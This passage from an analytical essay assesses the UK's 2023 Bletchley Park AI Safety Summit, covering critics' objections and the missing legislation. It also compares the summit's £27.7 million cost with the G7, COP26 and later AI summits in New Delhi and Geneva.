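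Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that the agreements contained little detail, and thought the word "summit" had led people to expect a binding treaty from what was really a conference. But he argued that Britain had not competed to host the event, as cities do for the Olympics, and that if Sunak had not called it, nobody would have held a better one. He also thought that governments and big companies need deadlines to get things done, and that the summit provided one.

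Martin had ties to the summit. He attended the first day, and Jonathan Black, one of its two lead negotiators, had been on leave at the same Oxford school. He is probably right that no other government was about to call such a meeting in 2023. His claim that the alternative was "nothing" is less certain, because the EU was already finishing its AI Act and the White House had obtained promises from the main companies. Martin also suggested that the summit had pushed the United States into publishing its own AI policy that week. The timing fits, but he offered no other evidence.

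Carissa Véliz, also at Oxford, said the summit would be a success if it eventually led to an adequate and binding international agreement on AI ethics, and a failure if it left only "a few nice photos" and a vague declaration. Three years later there is no such agreement, but the summit has left much more than photos, including the scientific report and the institute that tests models. Her colleague Robert Trager had called those two initiatives a "real show of leadership".

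Other Oxford researchers objected to the summit's subject. Lulu Shi said that concentrating on human extinction distracted from harms that AI was already causing, such as surveillance systems that punish marginalised groups. Brent Mittelstadt said the summit had effectively ignored a large body of research on AI ethics and regulation. Even Martin had some sympathy with the objection, recalling that governments once worried about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day.

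Events since the summit have strengthened the case for its focus on extreme risks. In 2023 loss of control over AI could easily seem a remote worry, but in November 2026 the government's own institute warned that AI able to improve itself had come much closer. This doesn't rebut Shi's criticism, because the harms she described were also real and a government can work on both. But her complaint is about attention, and there is no sign that DSIT cut any work on present harms to pay for the summit.

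Some complaints about who was left out are stronger than others. Isabel Hardman wrote in *What has Sunak’s AI summit achieved?* that the government, by refusing to invite the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, had let unions say Sunak was not interested in jobs and workers' rights. In the Commons, Labour's Kevin Brennan asked why the creative industries had been left out, and two Scottish National Party MPs asked the same about the devolved governments. Donelan replied that not everybody could attend a two-day meeting on frontier AI, that ministers had held roundtables with the creative industries before the summit, and that AI was a matter for the UK government. She had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts days before.

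A roundtable beforehand is a poor substitute for a seat at the summit, but civil society did better than the unions. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, had warned that civil society voices might be excluded. After watching the live stream, he told PoliticsHome he was "pleasantly surprised" (*AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*).

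The companies had plenty of access, and some academics thought they had too much. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters worried that the leading developers benefit from mystifying non-specialists. Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, called the testing agreement the result of a successful year of lobbying, because requiring government approval would keep out small competitors. He misread the agreement, which did not require anyone's approval.

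The most lasting criticism is the lack of legislation. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that effective governance "must be backed by legislation", and pointed to the coming King's Speech, in which the government lists its planned laws, as a chance to start. The speech contained no bill on frontier AI, though Matt Rodda told the Commons that it did include one on pedicabs. Greg Clark called the summit a success, but he also told PoliticsHome that ministers would have to act if government testers found something dangerous in a model, and that nobody had decided how.

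Donelan accepted that Britain would "eventually have to legislate", but wanted to understand the risks first. Neither her government nor the Labour government that followed has passed such a law. That is a fair criticism of both governments, but only partly of the summit. The summit would have cost the same if a bill had followed, though a law could have made it better value by giving the new institute a right to test models.

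Finally, some observers suspected that the event was for Sunak's benefit. He ended it by interviewing Elon Musk, which Martin called "silly". Helen Margetts, an Oxford political scientist, was uncomfortable that a prime minister was asking a technology magnate questions instead of answering them. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that the effort put into the summit suggested Sunak was thinking about his legacy and perhaps his next job.

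Gill's overall verdict was still favourable. He wrote that the summit had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones", and that its results were at the upper end of what would have seemed plausible two weeks earlier. He was a little generous, since he said developers had agreed to submit their models for testing, a firmer commitment than the published text contains. Robert Buckland, a Conservative former justice secretary, took the plan for further summits as a sign that this one "wasn't just a publicity stunt".

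Sunak's motives matter to the taxpayer only if they increased the summit's cost. If they did, it was most likely through the choice of Bletchley Park, which was an excellent setting for photographs but needed a temporary conference centre in its grounds.

### Compared with other spending

The summit cost DSIT about £13.9 million for each of its two days. The total comes to roughly £185,000 for each of the 150 or so representatives in the official count, or closer to £270,000 if attendance was "just over one hundred people", as Martin put it. These averages overstate how lavish the event was, because the organisers also had to provide for delegations' staff, journalists and security, and some of the money may have paid for months of preparation.

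DSIT and its public bodies spent around £13 billion in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office. The summit's £27.7 million was about 0.2% of that, but most of the £13 billion was research funding, and almost any conference would look cheap by comparison.

A better comparison is with other government spending on AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Donelan offered researchers grants of up to £8.5 million in total. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, the grants were for studying how society can cope with AI, for example by getting online platforms to curb fake images instead of relying on changes to the models that make them. Bletchley cost more than three times as much as that whole programme, and about as much as running the AI Security Institute for five and a half months at its current average funding of £60 million a year.

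The summit's opportunity cost is what DSIT could have bought with the same money. Three more rounds of grants would have added substantially to a small field. But grants could not have got American and Chinese ministers to sign the same document, so whether the summit was the better use of the money depends on how much those signatures were worth.

It is also doubtful that DSIT would have spent the money on research. The department underspent its day-to-day budget that year even after paying for the summit, and without the summit it might just have underspent by more. Officials could not have known in the summer of 2023 that there would be an underspend, but it suggests that a lack of money did not stop them from funding more AI safety research that year.

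### Compared with other summits

Governments have published costs for several other summits, but they count different things. Policing makes the biggest difference.

| Event | Length | Official figure | Does it include policing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 2 days | £27.7 million | Not stated |
| G7 in Cornwall, 2021 | 3 days | £90.7 million | Yes, about £52.7 million of it |
| COP26 in Glasgow, 2021 | 13 days | £145.4 million | It is the policing cost only |
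| AI summit in New Delhi, 2026 | 6 days | 650 million rupees (roughly £5 million) | Not stated |
| AI summit in Geneva, 2027 | 2 days | About 6 million Swiss francs (£5–6 million), an estimate | Not stated |

The closest comparison to the Bletchley summit is the G7 summit, where the leaders of seven large democracies meet each year. Michael Ellis (2022), then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament the total cost of the 2021 G7 summit in Cornwall and how much of it went on police and security. Almost 1,500 local police officers and staff worked on the summit, along with 5,000 officers from other forces. The total excludes that year's other G7 meetings of ministers and advisers.

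Without policing and security, the Cornwall summit cost about £38.0 million, or £12.7 million a day. If DSIT's £27.7 million also excludes policing, the two events cost nearly the same per day, and inflation between 2021 and 2023 is enough to explain the difference. If it includes policing, Bletchley was much cheaper. Either way, Bletchley was not unusually expensive for a British summit with world leaders, although it had fewer of them than Cornwall, where eleven national leaders took part, including Britain's. Many of the countries at Bletchley sent ministers.

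COP26, the UN climate conference, was much larger, with more than 38,000 attendees, including 120 world leaders, by the UK government's count. The Scottish Police Authority's *COP26 Finance Update* (2022) lists extra policing costs of £60.1 million for Police Scotland, £48.2 million for officers from other forces and £37.1 million for accommodation. Together, these costs were more than five times what DSIT spent on Bletchley, and they exclude the value of the other work that Scottish officers would have been doing.

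The cost of COP26 itself is harder to find. The Cabinet Office received a budget increase of £195.5 million for the conference in 2021–22, and later told Parliament in a written answer that COP26 and the G7 together had added "some £0.3bn" to its costs that year. Some of the policing money probably passed through the same budget, so adding it to these figures would count it twice.

Bletchley looks expensive next to India's AI Impact Summit, which brought in more than the government had reported spending on it. The government had spent 650 million rupees by 9 March 2026, a minister told the Indian parliament, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. Sales of exhibition space and related services brought in 690 million rupees, according to Deccan Herald's *AI Impact Summit generated Rs 69 cr in revenue* (2026). But the Indian summit was partly a trade fair,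 attended by about 600,000 people by the count in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Britain could hardly have sold stands at a closed meeting of 150, and charging companies for space would have worsened the complaints about their influence.

The Geneva summit is more like Bletchley. It will last two days, on 21 and 22 June 2027, at Palexpo, an existing exhibition and conference centre, according to the Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the "main event" alone will cost 6 million francs, so the final bill could be higher. The estimate is about a fifth of what DSIT spent, perhaps partly because Palexpo already has halls, power and security gates.

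No official cost for the Paris summit has come to light. The Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, reviewed the summit as part of the national AI strategy in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It called the summit a success and listed the declarations, partnerships and investments announced there, but gave no cost for the summit.

### Why the value is hard to establish

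Neither the government nor the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, appears to have published an evaluation of the Bletchley summit. The National Audit Office's overview of DSIT for 2023–24 is a general introduction to the department. The summit took 0.2% of the department's budget, which makes it an unlikely subject for a full audit.

Ellis's statement on the G7 shows what ministers could have published about Bletchley. He volunteered the total, gave the policing cost separately and listed what he thought the country had gained. Without a breakdown for Bletchley, nobody outside government can tell whether DSIT paid a reasonable price for the marquees or a high one because it was in a hurry.

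The G7 statement also shows how weak official estimates of a summit's benefits can be. Ellis said that at least £28.7 million had gone to Cornwall's businesses, council and police. Much of that was government spending, so it was a cost to taxpayers as well as a gain for Cornwall. He also quoted the local tourist board's estimate that the publicity was worth at least £50 million. Milton Keynes may have gained in the same ways, but that would be little evidence that the summit made AI safer.

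The summit's main results were diplomatic and have no market price. It was arguably worth far more than £27.7 million if it reduced the chance of an AI disaster even slightly, but the same argument would justify almost any spending on AI safety, including the grants that the money could have funded instead.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the summit. Martin compared it with no meeting at all, which is a fair way to judge whether Sunak should have called one. Whether it was worth the price depends on how it compares with a cheaper version of the same meeting, perhaps in a London conference centre with a few more months of planning. Kamala Harris and the Chinese delegation would probably have come to that too. Donelan told MPs that all the delegates had remarked on the importance of the historic setting, but there is no evidence that the setting changed what they agreed to.
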